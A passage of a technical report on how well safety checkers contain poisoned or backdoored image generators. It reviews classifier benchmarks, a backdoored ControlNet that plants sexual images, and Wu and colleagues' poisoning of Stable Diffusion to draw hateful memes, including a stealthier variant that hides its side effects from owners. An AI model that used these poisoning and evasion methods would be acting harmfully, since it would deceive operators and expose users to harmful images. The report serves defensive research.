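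An operator trying to contain a poisoned or backdoored generator can add a category by writing a sentence, whereas the Stable Diffusion checker would need new weights. But this works only if the model can recognise the content and responds to the new sentence. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* includes a benchmark for this, on which SafeGuard-VL did better than earlier models that had learned only from labelled examples. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) is a later benchmark on the same problem.

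### UnsafeBench

Qu and colleagues compared these designs on one set of images. They wrote 158 search terms covering the 11 categories of OpenAI's 2022 content policy for DALL-E, and collected 12,932 images. The real-world images came from LAION-5B, a huge index of web images, and the AI-generated ones from Lexica, a gallery of mostly Stable Diffusion output. Three of the researchers labelled the images by majority vote. After they dropped the unclear ones, 10,146 remained, of which about half were AI-generated and 4,048 were labelled unsafe. The labellers agreed only moderately (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so even a perfect classifier would disagree with some labels.

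They tested five conventional classifiers: Q16, MHSC, the Stable Diffusion checker, an NSFW detector from LAION, and NudeNet's whole-image classifier. They also asked three general vision-language models (LLaVA, InstructBLIP and OpenAI's GPT-4V) whether each picture was safe, using three differently worded prompts and taking the majority answer. The measure is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged images that are unsafe) and recall (the detection rate):

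F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table gives scores on real and generated images combined. A dash means the classifier does not cover the category. The "Flag all" column gives a baseline, the F1 score of a classifier that calls every image unsafe. It was added for this report and calculated from the image counts.

| Category | Share unsafe | Flag all | Q16 | MHSC | LLaVA | InstructBLIP | GPT-4V |
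|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 65% | 0.79 | – | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Violence | 42% | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Shocking | 52% | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Hate | 16% | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Harassment | 22% | 0.37 | 0.48 | – | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| Self-harm | 19% | 0.31 | 0.48 | – | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| Illegal activity | 52% | 0.69 | 0.57 | – | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
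| Deception | 35% | 0.52 | 0.65 | – | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Political | 59% | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Health | 36% | 0.53 | 0.50 | – | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Spam | 40% | 0.57 | – | – | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.54 |

The classifiers that target only sexual content scored 0.79 (the Stable Diffusion checker), 0.74 (LAION's detector) and 0.62 (NudeNet) on sexual images.

Qu and colleagues conclude that classifiers detect sexual and shocking images best, with average scores near 0.8, and hateful images much less well. The different baselines in the "Flag all" column weaken this comparison. Flagging every image scores 0.79 in the sexual category, where two thirds of the images are unsafe, but only 0.28 in the hate category. Q16 improves on this baseline more for hate than the Stable Diffusion checker does for sexual images. On violence, MHSC and LLaVA score below the baseline.

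F1 can also rank classifiers in the wrong order for containment. Q16 has the best F1 on hate, but Qu and colleagues report that it missed 30.6% of the hateful images, while GPT-4V missed 14.4%. GPT-4V scores lower because it flagged 42.5% of the harmless images, against 16.6% for Q16. Those harmless images came from searches for hateful material, so they are harder to judge than what most users generate. The false positive rate on ordinary traffic would presumably be lower. Fifty-eight hateful images got past both models, including a tattooed swastika and a well-known antisemitic caricature.

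### Real and generated images

Several of these classifiers were trained on photographs, but a safety checker has to judge generated images. On sexual images, F1 scores were lower for generated pictures than for real ones with the Stable Diffusion checker (0.73 versus 0.83), LAION's detector (0.68 versus 0.78) and NudeNet (0.60 versus 0.65). MHSC, which was trained on generated images, scored higher on generated pictures (0.82 versus 0.69). On violence, Q16 fell from 0.69 on real pictures to 0.61 on generated ones and GPT-4V from 0.77 to 0.71, while MHSC rose from a very poor 0.25 to 0.53.

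Similar shares of the real and generated images in these two categories are unsafe, so the changes probably reflect the classifiers. Among shocking images, however, 27% of the real ones and 72% of the generated ones are unsafe, so a classifier that made errors at the same rate on both would still appear to improve a good deal. There are only 44 generated hateful images, too few to support much of a conclusion.

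Qu and colleagues found that the classifiers' errors often occurred on images with an artistic style or a grid of small pictures. They tested this on 17 realistic unsafe photographs that the classifiers had judged correctly. They used Stable Diffusion to turn the photographs gradually into oil paintings, and separately repeated them in grids of up to 16. NudeNet, LAION's detector and Q16 generally made more mistakes as either change increased. The sample is tiny, but the result is worrying for containment because an attacker can choose the style of the planted images as easily as their subject.

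Qu and colleagues also added faint noise, calculated to mislead each classifier, to images it had judged correctly. With their strongest method, the five conventional classifiers got at most 0.3% of the altered images right, while LLaVA and InstructBLIP still got 59% and 57% of the generated ones right. They couldn't use the method on GPT-4V because it requires access to a model's internals. They added the noise to finished images, but a poisoned generator would have to learn to produce it, and they didn't test whether one could.

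### Benchmarks since then

UnsafeBench dates from 2024, and GPT-4V is several generations old. *SingGuard* (2026), published in June, tests newer moderation models on UnsafeBench and on separate sets of sexual images, hateful memes, weapons, crime scenes and violence. The models get only the picture. These are the F1 scores of three of them:

| Model | UnsafeBench | Sexual (NSFW) | Hateful memes | Weapons | Crime scenes | Violence |
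|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard3-Vision | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| SafeGuard-VL | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| LLaVAShield | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

LlamaGuard3-Vision would be adequate against a generator poisoned toward sexual images but nearly useless against one poisoned toward weapons. SafeGuard-VL and LLaVAShield don't have this weakness. *SingGuard* describes hateful memes as the hardest set for every model, because classifying them requires reading the words, interpreting the picture and recognizing which groups are the targets. The best score on them is below 0.87. Yet all three models above did worse on the 11-category UnsafeBench than on the memes. LLaVAShield's perfect score on violence suggests that the set was easy or had few harmless pictures. *SingGuard* is a paper about a competing product, so somebody else should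 repeat these measurements before an operator relies on them.

Measurements of the same classifier can vary considerably. ShieldGemma 2's developers report an F1 score of 64.2% on UnsafeBench's sexual images, while *KidsNanny* measured 76.68% on what should be the same images. *KidsNanny* suggests that a different threshold, prompt wording or selection of images could explain the gap.

*When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compared safety checkers with human judgments on 400 generated images. Two people labelled each image safe or unsafe and settled disagreements by discussion. The Stable Diffusion checker matched their labels on 59.0% of the images, MHSC on 73.5%, and OpenAI's Moderation API, a free service for developers, on 89.2%.

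According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), the Moderation API checks images only for sexual content, violence and self-harm, and applies its hate and harassment categories to text alone. Hateful memes from a poisoned generator could therefore get past it for the same reason that gore gets past the Stable Diffusion checker.

### Offensive words inside images

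Early image generators could hardly spell, but newer ones can draw a legible slur on a shop sign. Most image classifiers look for offensive scenes rather than offensive text. Kumar, Blanchard and colleagues prompted four generators to draw images containing offensive words and ran three checks on the results (*Beautiful Images, Toxic Words*, AAAI 2026). Two were MHSC and the Stable Diffusion checker. The third used optical character recognition (OCR) to extract the words and passed them to Detoxify, a classifier for toxic text. The table gives the share of images that each check missed.

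| Generator | MHSC | Stable Diffusion checker | OCR and Detoxify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 86% | 67% | 24% |
| DeepFloyd IF | 94% | 66% | 39% |
| FLUX | 84% | 54% | 9% |
| SDXL | 93% | 73% | 50% |

The older checker did better than MHSC, even though its concepts are purely sexual. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to CLIP's ability to connect image content with text, which lets the checker catch some words it wasn't designed to detect. OCR did best on FLUX and worst on SDXL. Kumar and colleagues found that a small spelling error is enough to stop the text classifier from recognising a word that people can still read easily, so a generator that spells badly is harder to check. Some of the missed images may also contain words too garbled to offend anyone.

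Detoxify flagged every offensive word when it checked the prompts, but the user of a poisoned generator never types the word, so checking prompts doesn't help and the miss rates in the table still apply. Kumar and colleagues also note that some words are offensive only next to a particular picture. "Penetrating" is harmless in an illustration about computer security, but a check that looks only at the extracted text can't distinguish that use from an offensive one.

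Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is Safety Checker Still Safe?*, hide offensive text in the arrangement of ordinary objects. They report that these images get past the Safety Checker, and they propose an extended version that detects the hidden text without new training. OCR would probably also work poorly on these images, since it is designed to recognize letters.

### What a hosted service adds

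Companies that offer image generation over the internet usually combine several checks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) is unusual in reporting how well each one works alone. A request passes through these stages:

1. Text classifiers check the prompt, and the service refuses requests that break its policy.
2. A "safety reasoning model", a multimodal model trained to apply OpenAI's content policies, checks the text and any uploaded pictures that go into the image generator.
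3. The generator produces the image.
4. The safety reasoning model checks the finished image before the user sees it.

To measure this, OpenAI wrote prompts intended to produce forbidden images and ran them through the generator. An AI grader judged each result ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus to determine whether the image broke the rules. OpenAI then counted how many of the forbidden images the prompt check and the image check would each have stopped, both in the standard mode and in a "thinking" mode, where a reasoning model works on the request first. The last row of the table is calculated from the others by subtraction.

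| | Standard | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Forbidden images among them | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the prompt check | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught by the image check | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Caught by at least one | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Missed by the image check | 87 (12.7%) | 107 (23.1%) |

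OpenAI's headline result is that 99.1% of the standard mode's outputs were safe. Most of that 99.1% comes from the 2,427 images that weren't forbidden to begin with, so the figure is a weak measure of how well the checks work.

If someone had poisoned the generator, the prompt check would find nothing to refuse in an innocent user's request. The check on uploaded pictures would help only if the trigger were in an uploaded picture and also broke the policy. Thinking mode produces fewer forbidden images because OpenAI trained the model to turn harmful requests into safe ones, but that training wouldn't help with a request that is already harmless, such as one for a photo of a cat. Only the check on the finished image would remain, and if it performed as it did in the test, 12.7% of planted images would reach the user in standard mode instead of 3.9%, and 23.1% in thinking mode instead of 12.5%.

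Even those figures may be optimistic. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, which covers the next version, describes the safety reasoning model as trained to reason about the prompt's intent as well as about policy. If the model considers the prompt when it judges the image, an innocent prompt could make a borderline image look acceptable. If the grader shares some of the safety reasoning model's weaknesses, the test would also fail to count the images that both miss.

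The Images 2.5 card gives results by category but doesn't separate the prompt check from the image check. For the Sunburst model, forbidden images reached the user on 0.52% of the sexual prompts, 0.64% of the violent ones and 0.36% of the hateful ones. These rates include prompts that Sunburst answered with a safe picture, which it did for most of the violent and hateful prompts but hardly any of the sexual ones. Among prompts that ended in a block or a forbidden image, about 0.6% of the sexual ones got through, compared with 3.8% of the violent ones and 2.9% of the hateful ones. So this modern service still catches sexual content more reliably, though the gap is much smaller than in the open classifiers. These percentages are probably based on very few images. ETV Bharat's *Images 2.6* (2026) reports that OpenAI released another version on 4 November 2026.

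### Tests without a poisoned generator

All of these tests used images from the web, from users or from prompts written to provoke a normal generator, and none used the output of a poisoned one. This matters because a benchmark's miss rate is an average over thousands of unrelated pictures, whereas an attack may produce the same few pictures again and again. If a classifier has a miss rate of 13% on a benchmark and an attacker plants variations on a single image, the classifier will probably catch nearly all of them or nearly none, depending on that image. The 13% is then closer to the chance that an image picked at random would get past the classifier, and attackers can test their images beforehand instead of picking at random.

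A hosted service makes such testing harder, since outsiders don't have a copy of its checker and may lose their accounts if they submit many forbidden images. The benchmarks don't measure this advantage over a downloadable classifier.

### Choosing a threshold

An operator can always lower a checker's miss rate by making it stricter, but this also produces more false positives. A classifier that returns a score becomes stricter when the operator lowers the score at which it blocks an image. In an invented example, a service generates 100,000 images a day, of which 100 are harmful images from a poisoned generator.

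| Block if score is above | Miss rate | False positive rate | Harmful images shown | Harmless images blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 40% | 0.1% | 40 | about 100 |
| 0.5 | 15% | 2% | 15 | about 2,000 |
| 0.2 | 5% | 15% | 5 | about 15,000 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 stops 25 more harmful images and blocks about 1,900 more harmless ones, or 76 for each additional harmful image stopped. Lowering it again to 0.2 stops only 10 more harmful images and blocks another 13,000 harmless ones, or 1,300 for each. An operator of a service for children might accept blocking that many harmless images, but most other operators would lose their customers.

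Harmful images are rare in this example, as they would be on most services, so even a 2% false positive rate makes harmless images a large share of those blocked. At the middle threshold, they make up about 96%. This problem doesn't show up on a benchmark like UnsafeBench, because 40% of its images are unsafe.

Some checkers have no score threshold to adjust. Q16 picks the closer of two embeddings, and a vision-language model may answer only "safe" or "unsafe". The operator can still reword the vision-language model's prompt. In UnsafeBench, GPT-4V's overall F1 score was 0.61 when the prompt only asked for a verdict, and 0.68 or 0.71 when it included a definition of unsafe content.

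Adding a second classifier and blocking whatever either one flags also makes the system stricter. Researchers often combine Q16, which covers violence, with NudeNet, which covers nudity. Qu and colleagues calculated an F1 score of 0.665 for the pair across the categories the two classifiers cover. Combining them fills a gap in coverage that no threshold change could fill, but it also adds together their false positives.

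## A ControlNet poisoned to produce sexual images

Checkers generally detect sexual content better than violence or hate, so a generator poisoned to produce sexual images should be the easiest kind to contain. *Backdoors in Conditional Diffusion* (Lapid and Dubin, 2025) describes such an attack. Lapid and Dubin used a classifier for sexual images to decide whether each attack had worked, so their success rates give some evidence about containment, although they weren't testing safety checkers.

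### How ControlNet steers a generator

Lapid and Dubin tampered with a ControlNet, an add-on that lets people steer an image generator with a picture as well as a prompt. An architect, for example, may want a realistic image of a house they have sketched, and no prompt can describe where every wall goes. Zhang, Rao and Agrawala introduced ControlNet in *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023). Software first reduces the user's picture to a control map, which may show the edges of objects, their distance from the camera or the pose of a person. The generator then produces an image that fits the map.

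Zhang and colleagues lock the generator's own weights and train only the add-on, which builds on the generator's existing encoding layers. The connections between the two start at zero, so an untrained ControlNet has no effect on the image and can't damage it. Lapid and Dubin write the combined model as a sum:

noise estimate = locked generator's estimate + ControlNet's correction

The generator removes noise over many steps, and the ControlNet adds a correction at each one. A poisoned ControlNet can therefore strongly influence the image, even though the generator itself is clean.

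People share ControlNets on sites such as Hugging Face, separately from the generators they work with. So an operator could download Stable Diffusion from a trusted source, confirm that nobody has altered it, and still introduce a backdoor by adding a poisoned ControlNet.

### The attack and its success rates

*Control ControlNet* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) had already described a backdoor in a ControlNet. In Lapid and Dubin's version, the trigger is a small logo that appears in the user's picture and remains visible in the control map. They trained the ControlNet on ordinary examples mixed with a few that paired the logo with a fixed sexual image. After this training, a map with the logo produces something close to that image whatever the prompt, while other maps give normal results.

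They used 1,000 training images from ImageNet, which has photographs of varied objects, and another 1,000 from CelebA-HQ, which has celebrity faces. The poisoned share of each set was 1%, 5% or 10%, so the smallest attack used only about ten poisoned examples. They tested each model on 100 images. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Images | Generator | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
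|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Stable Diffusion v1.5 | 91% | 100% | 89% |
| ImageNet | Stable Diffusion v2 | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| ImageNet | SDXL | 8% | 61% | 78% |
| CelebA-HQ | Stable Diffusion v1.5 | 64% | 96% | 96% |
| CelebA-HQ | Stable Diffusion v2 | 98% | 74% | 92% |
| CelebA-HQ | SDXL | 11% | 100% | 84% |

The SDXL rows come from a third-party summary on the website Papernotes, which covers the version of *Backdoors in Conditional Diffusion* presented at the AAAI 2026 conference. It also reports success rates of 80%, 99% and 74% for a backdoor triggered through pose maps on version 1.5.

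The paper's abstract gives a success rate of 90–98% with 1% poisoning, but this omits the 64% on faces with version 1.5. The rates also don't rise steadily with the amount of poison. The summary gives overfitting as the reason for the drops at 10%, but that wouldn't explain why version 2 fell from 98% to 74% on faces and then recovered to 92%. A test on 100 images can easily be off by several percentage points, but not by 24. Perhaps the results vary a lot between training runs.

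### A success rate that includes detection

Lapid and Dubin counted an image as a success only if a classifier for sexual images scored it above 0.7 and its CLIP embedding had a similarity above 0.7 to that of the attacker's target image.

The first condition is the same test a safety checker applies. An operator who ran this classifier on every finished image and blocked any that scored above 0.7, or above any lower threshold, would have blocked every success in the table. With 5% poisoning on ImageNet, for example, version 1.5 produced 100 successes from 100 triggered requests, and none of those images would have reached a user.

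Attack success rates usually estimate the emission rate. In this study, the success rate is the share of triggered requests that produce the attacker's image *and* set off the classifier. The better the attack did by this measure, the better the classifier would have contained it. The success rate also sets an upper limit on what could have escaped:

harmful images shown ≤ triggered requests × (1 − attack success rate)

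For versions 1.5 and 2, the upper limit is between 0 and 36 images per 100 requests, depending on the row and the amount of poison. The true number was probably lower, because some images not counted as successes must have been ordinary pictures from failed attacks, and others may have set off the classifier without resembling the target.

But the uncounted images would also include any sexual images that scored 0.7 or less, and the success rates don't show how many there were. In follow-up tests of version 2 on faces, the average score was only about 0.5 to 0.7, so some images scored below the threshold. These could have been normal faces or sexual images that the classifier underrated, and someone would have to look at them to tell. For SDXL with 1% poisoning, the upper limit on missed sexual images is about 90 per 100 requests, which is too high to be useful, although the attack most likely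 failed in most cases.

The classifier appears to be *NSFW Classifier*, whose Hugging Face page reports an accuracy of 92%. That figure is the developer's own and doesn't separate missed images from false positives. According to the dataset's Hugging Face page, the training data has five classes: drawing, hentai, neutral, porn and sexy. The classifier specialises in the kind of content the attackers planted, so other checkers, including Stable Diffusion's, may do worse.

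Lapid and Dubin also had no reason to evade the classifier, because doing so would have lowered their own success rate. If a backdoor produced sexual images that all scored 0.6, they would all pass a checker set to 0.7, but the study's method would count the attack's success rate as zero. The table therefore doesn't show how well the classifier would detect content chosen to avoid flags.

### Other attacks scored with detectors

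*Erased but Not Forgotten* (Grebe, Braun and colleagues, 2025), another backdoor study, also uses a detector to determine what counts as a success in part of its evaluation. It is about concept erasure, in which developers fine-tune a generator so that it can no longer draw something, such as nudity or a particular person. Grebe and colleagues planted a link between a trigger and the unwanted concept before the erasure, then tested whether the trigger still worked afterwards. They tried five erasure methods and three attacks, including Struppek and colleagues' attack on the text encoder.

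The test of celebrity erasure used a face classifier that recognises 2,300 famous people. The strongest attack, which alters the whole denoising network, restored the erased person in 57% of cases on average and in up to 82% with one erasure method. An operator who ran the same classifier and blocked that person would catch every image counted as a success. The usual safety checkers would pass these images because they have no category for a particular actor. A success rate measured with a detector is therefore evidence of containment only for an operator who runs that detector and blocks what it finds.

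Grebe and colleagues measured sexual content by counting exposed body parts. Their attacks multiplied the count by up to nine, and the strongest attack multiplied it by 2.9 on average. Detectors such as NudeNet also identify exposed body parts, so they would probably flag many of these images. The factors can't be converted into a detection rate, though, because one image may contain several exposed parts and a checker needs to detect only one to block it.

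Duan and colleagues' experiment with images of blood is better evidence on this point. Their judges were separate from the checkers, so the experiment could reveal which images the checkers missed as well as which they blocked. The same procedure would work on the poisoned ControlNet, with people or a separate model deciding which images are sexual.

### What a block tells the operator

When someone asks for a picture of a house and the checker blocks the result as sexual, it may be a false positive, but it could also be the first visible sign of a backdoor. Lapid and Dubin found that their poisoned models still worked normally on ordinary inputs, so routine quality tests wouldn't reveal the backdoor.

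The total number of blocks is a weak signal. Suppose a service generates 100,000 images a day, and its checker has a false positive rate of 2%. (All the figures in this example are invented.) The checker blocks about 2,000 harmless images a day. Someone then poisons the service's ControlNet, and 100 requests a day contain the trigger. If the checker flags 90 of the resulting images, the daily total rises to about 2,090. Even without an attack, the total would vary from day to day, with a standard deviation of

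√(100,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 44

The increase is only about two standard deviations, and chance alone would produce one that large roughly every 40 days. It would stand out if it continued for a week or two and nothing else changed. But the total also depends on what users ask for. The Stable Diffusion checker tends to block pictures of Donald Trump in a swimsuit, so there could easily be 90 extra blocks on a day when many people request one.

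The operator can learn more by repeating individual requests. Suppose the operator picks 100 blocked requests at random each day and runs each one ten more times. The reruns have to use the user's original control map, because it contains the trigger, but each starts from different noise. If a harmless request has a 2% chance of a flag on every run, the chance of at least *k* flags in ten is

P(at least k) = sum over i from k to 10 of C(10, i) × 0.02^i × 0.98^(10 − i)

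where C(10, i) is the number of ways to choose which *i* of the ten runs are flagged.

| Flags in ten reruns | Chance for a harmless request | False alarms from 100 harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 18% | 18 |
| At least 2 | 1.6% | 1.6 |
| At least 3 | 0.09% | 0.09 |
| At least 4 | 0.003% | 0.003 |

A backdoored request has a 90% chance of being flagged on each run, so it will almost certainly get at least four flags. If the operator investigates only requests that reach four flags, false alarms should occur about once a year, compared with once every 12 days for a threshold of three. About 4% of the blocked requests in this example contain the trigger, so a sample of 100 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. The test would therefore probably find the backdoor on the first day, and it requires 1,000 extra images, or 1% of the service's normal output.

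The calculation is too optimistic because the 2% is an average over all harmless requests, and the harmless requests that get blocked are disproportionately ones the checker tends to misjudge. For example, the Stable Diffusion checker flagged 8 of 15 images generated from Rando and colleagues' prompt for Donald Trump in a swimsuit. At that rate, a harmless request would be flagged at least four times in ten reruns almost 90% of the time.

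To deal with this, the operator can run the same requests through a ControlNet from a trusted source. If the subject of the picture triggers the checker, it will probably keep flagging the images. If a backdoor caused the flags, nearly all of them should disappear. Looking at a few of the blocked images would be even quicker, since a person can immediately tell a politician in swimming trunks from the same naked figure appearing in response to ten unrelated requests. Either way, the operator has to record what was blocked and the control map that produced it. A service that only replaces the image with a black square, as the Stable Diffusion checker does, loses this evidence.

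### Blank images and repeated attempts

Even when the checker blocks every sexual image, the user doesn't get the picture they asked for. The attack then denies people a service instead of exposing them to sexual images, which may be enough for the attacker. If the trigger were a company's real logo, for example, the generator might stop working for the company's staff on any picture of their products. Some services also suspend users whose requests repeatedly lead to forbidden images, so an innocent user could lose their account.

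Lapid and Dubin are particularly concerned with companies that use ControlNet to produce training images for other models. In that setting, there may be no user to complain about a blank image. If the checker removes every image made from a map with the trigger, the finished collection will lack those images, and the company may not notice unless it counts how many were blocked.

A person who gets a blank image will often try again, and some services may do so automatically. This can undo much of the protection. Take the emission rate of 95% and detection rate of 90% from the first illustration in this report. A single triggered request has an 85.5% chance of a block, a 9.5% chance of showing a harmful image and a 5% chance of showing a harmless one. If the user keeps trying until an image appears, the chance that it is harmful is

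9.5 / (9.5 + 5) = 66%

This assumes that the checker is equally likely to catch the image on each attempt, regardless of earlier results. Lapid and Dubin's backdoor produces such similar images that the checker would probably block all of them or none, so retrying would add less risk than if the results were independent. An operator would still do well to limit automatic retries after a block.

The service will remain unreliable for these users until the operator removes the backdoor. This can be easy with a poisoned ControlNet, because the attack leaves the generator unchanged and the operator only has to replace the add-on. Reducing the strength of the ControlNet's correction may help in the meantime. In Lapid and Dubin's tests, the backdoor had almost no effect at strengths below 0.4 (full strength is 1), but the user's picture also has less influence on the result at those settings.

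An operator who can't find a replacement could try to repair the ControlNet by training it further on clean data, a defence Lapid and Dubin propose. This extra training reduced the attack's success rate from 96% to 25% on faces, but only from 100% to 93% on ImageNet. According to the summary of their paper, this may be because faces are similar enough for the clean examples to overwrite the backdoor consistently, whereas ImageNet's pictures are too varied. On a general-purpose service, the repair might therefore leave the checker with nearly as many images to block as before.

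## A generator poisoned to turn “a photo of a cat” into hateful memes

Lapid and Dubin planted sexual images, which most safety checkers are designed to catch. Wu and colleagues instead planted hateful memes, in a study posted in October 2023 and published at USENIX Security in 2025. These memes spread contempt for a particular group, often in a form that outsiders don't recognise. A checker can therefore apply its rules correctly and still let one through.

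### Teaching the model that a meme is a cat

The study uses four memes. Pepe the Frog is a cartoon frog with a disputed meaning, since far-right groups use it but so do many other people. Happy Merchant is an antisemitic caricature. The other two are Porky and Sheeeit. For each meme, Wu and colleagues took these steps:

1. They searched a collection of images from the forum 4chan for variants of the meme. To do this, they computed embeddings with BLIP, a model that relates images to text much as CLIP does, and kept images whose cosine similarity to the meme was at least 0.9.
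2. They drew 50 of these variants at random and captioned them "a photo of a cat". In a second set of experiments, the caption was "a photo of a dog".
3. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v2 on 5, 10, 20 or 50 of the captioned images, going through them 40 times.
4. They gave the poisoned model the same caption as a prompt, generated 100 images and averaged their BLIP similarity to the original meme.

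The highest average Wu and colleagues report in this test is 81.34%, for Happy Merchant. This figure is an average cosine similarity, not the share of images that showed the meme. Even unrelated pictures score well above zero. When the researchers compared the clean model's pictures with one another, cats averaged about 87% similarity to other cats and 62% to trucks. A score of 81% is thus close to what two pictures of the same subject get.

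Twenty poisoning images were enough to make the output closely resemble the meme in all four cases. Five were enough for Happy Merchant, which reached 77.31%, but five images of Pepe gave only 52.85%, and that model still drew some real cats. With 50 images of Pepe, the cat's ears and whiskers almost disappeared and the frog's red lips appeared instead.

The exact wording of the prompt matters little. With Happy Merchant as the target, "an image of a cat" scored 80.50% and "a picture of a cat" 82.05%, although the attackers had used neither phrase in training. Blocking only the poisoned prompt would therefore achieve very little. The attack also worked on versions 1.5 and 2.1 of Stable Diffusion, with scores of 82.37% and 79.70%.

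Wu and colleagues don't report an attack success rate, so their study provides no emission rate for the formula at the start of this report. They also acknowledge that no people took part in the evaluation, so nobody from a targeted community judged how many of the images were recognisably hateful.

### Side effects on other prompts

The attackers wanted only requests for cats to produce the meme, but other requests produced it too. The table shows the generated images' average similarity to each meme after poisoning with 20 images captioned as cats.

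| Planted meme | Cat | Dog | Airplane | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pepe the Frog | 66.18% | 59.34% | 47.46% | 42.31% |
| Happy Merchant | 81.98% | 81.78% | 71.60% | 54.95% |
| Porky | 74.42% | 71.58% | 51.36% | 45.37% |
| Sheeeit | 72.66% | 65.30% | 42.09% | 38.74% |

(The Happy Merchant score for cats differs slightly from the 81.34% above, presumably because it comes from another batch of images.)

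With Happy Merchant, prompts for a dog were affected as badly as prompts for a cat, and even some airplanes and trucks resembled the caricature. Wu and colleagues attribute this to how similarly the model treats two prompts. To measure that, they generated 100 images for each prompt with the clean model and averaged the BLIP similarity over all 10,000 pairs of images, one from each prompt. Dogs were most similar to cats, followed by airplanes and trucks, and the side effects weakened in the same order for every meme.

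To measure the damage across ordinary prompts, they used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a common score for the quality of generated images. An image classifier called Inception turns every picture into a list of numbers, and FID compares the lists from two sets of pictures:

FID = |m₁ − m₂|² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the average lists for the two sets. The matrices C₁ and C₂ describe how much the numbers in each set vary and how they vary together, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. FID is zero if the averages and the variation match exactly, so lower is better. In their version of the test, Wu and colleagues had the model generate one image for each of 2,000 captions from MSCOCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs. They then used FID to compare these images with the original photographs. Hardly any of the captions ask for just a cat,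 so a large increase in FID means the poisoning has affected other prompts.

| | Pepe the Frog | Happy Merchant | Porky | Sheeeit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 40.404 | 40.404 | 40.404 | 40.404 |
| Poisoned model | 46.665 | 91.853 | 46.277 | 44.404 |
| Stealthier version | 42.136 | 49.375 | 40.432 | 42.611 |

Poisoning with Happy Merchant more than doubled FID, which would alarm anyone who checked, but poisoning with the other three memes raised it by only four to six points. An owner who downloads a customised model might well attribute that smaller rise to the customisation, so FID is a poor test for poisoning even when the attacker makes no effort to hide it.

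### Hiding the side effects

In the stealthier version, the attacker adds one ordinary photograph of a dog, captioned "a photo of a dog", to the 20 poisoned images. The resulting model generates normal dogs, airplanes and trucks again, but it still produces the meme when asked for a cat. For Happy Merchant, the extra photograph removed about 83% of the increase in FID.

The repair isn't perfect. The dog pictures' similarity to Happy Merchant fell by 10.92 percentage points, which would leave it at roughly 71%, so some probably still had traces of the caricature. The cat pictures' similarity fell by 5.39 points. The attacker also has to choose a subject close to the target. When Wu and colleagues added ten pictures of cartoon cars instead of one of a dog, requests for dogs still produced the meme, with a similarity of 80.16%.

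An attacker can do better still by giving up the free choice of prompt. BLIP's caption for Pepe is "a cartoon frog with a blue shirt". Five images of Pepe captioned "a photo of a cartoon frog" gave a similarity of 84.86%, compared with 49.32% when the caption said "dog". Wu and colleagues found a caption of this kind for each meme and added one ordinary picture of a cartoon dog. The four models then had FID scores between 40.2 and 41.9, practically the same as the clean model's.

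This makes the output checker more important, because side effects are what might stop an owner from using the model at all. Someone who asks for a dog and gets an antisemitic caricature will probably look for another model, and the checker then has nothing to contain. Suppose the basic attack affects one prompt in ten and the stealthier one affects one in a thousand. (These figures are invented.) If the owner tries 20 random prompts before launch, the chances of seeing at least one meme are

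basic attack: 1 − 0.9^20 = 88%

stealthier attack: 1 − 0.999^20 = 2%

If the service then handles 100,000 requests a day, the stealthier attack still affects 100 of them. The checker has to catch those images without earlier warning, and they are too few to stand out among its ordinary false positives.

Further training by the owner may not remove the poison either. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a poisoned model on ten pictures of Lightning McQueen, the racing car from the film *Cars*, captioned as a cartoon automobile. The model learned to draw the car, but its cat pictures were still more than 75% similar to Happy Merchant. This was one test with one meme, but many service owners customise the models they download.

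### Two findings about checkers, and a missing test

Wu and colleagues give two reasons to expect checkers to miss hateful memes. The first is that Stable Diffusion's built-in checker classifies Pepe the Frog as safe. They don't say how many pictures of Pepe they tried or how the pictures scored, and they cite only the checker's Hugging Face page. Still, one would expect this result, since the checker's blocked concepts are all sexual.

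The more serious finding is that MHSC was only 44.19% accurate on hateful memes, compared with above 90% overall, even though it is supposed to cover hateful images. If every picture in the test was a hateful meme, MHSC missed almost 56% of them.

Neither finding concerns the images that the poisoned models produced. Wu and colleagues didn't run a safety checker on those images, either in the main experiments or in the appendices. The study therefore shows that the attack works, but not how often a checker would detect the resulting images. Testing this would have taken little extra work, since they had already generated 100 images for each model and both checkers were available.

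A poisoned model generates variations on a meme, some of which may lack the details that a classifier relies on. With only five poisoned images, some outputs were cats with a few features of Pepe, which would probably be harder to classify than the original. But a caricature with exaggerated features might be easier to recognise than a typical meme from a test set. Until somebody runs the checkers on these images, 44.19% is at best a rough estimate of the share that MHSC would block.

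### When the harm depends on the viewer

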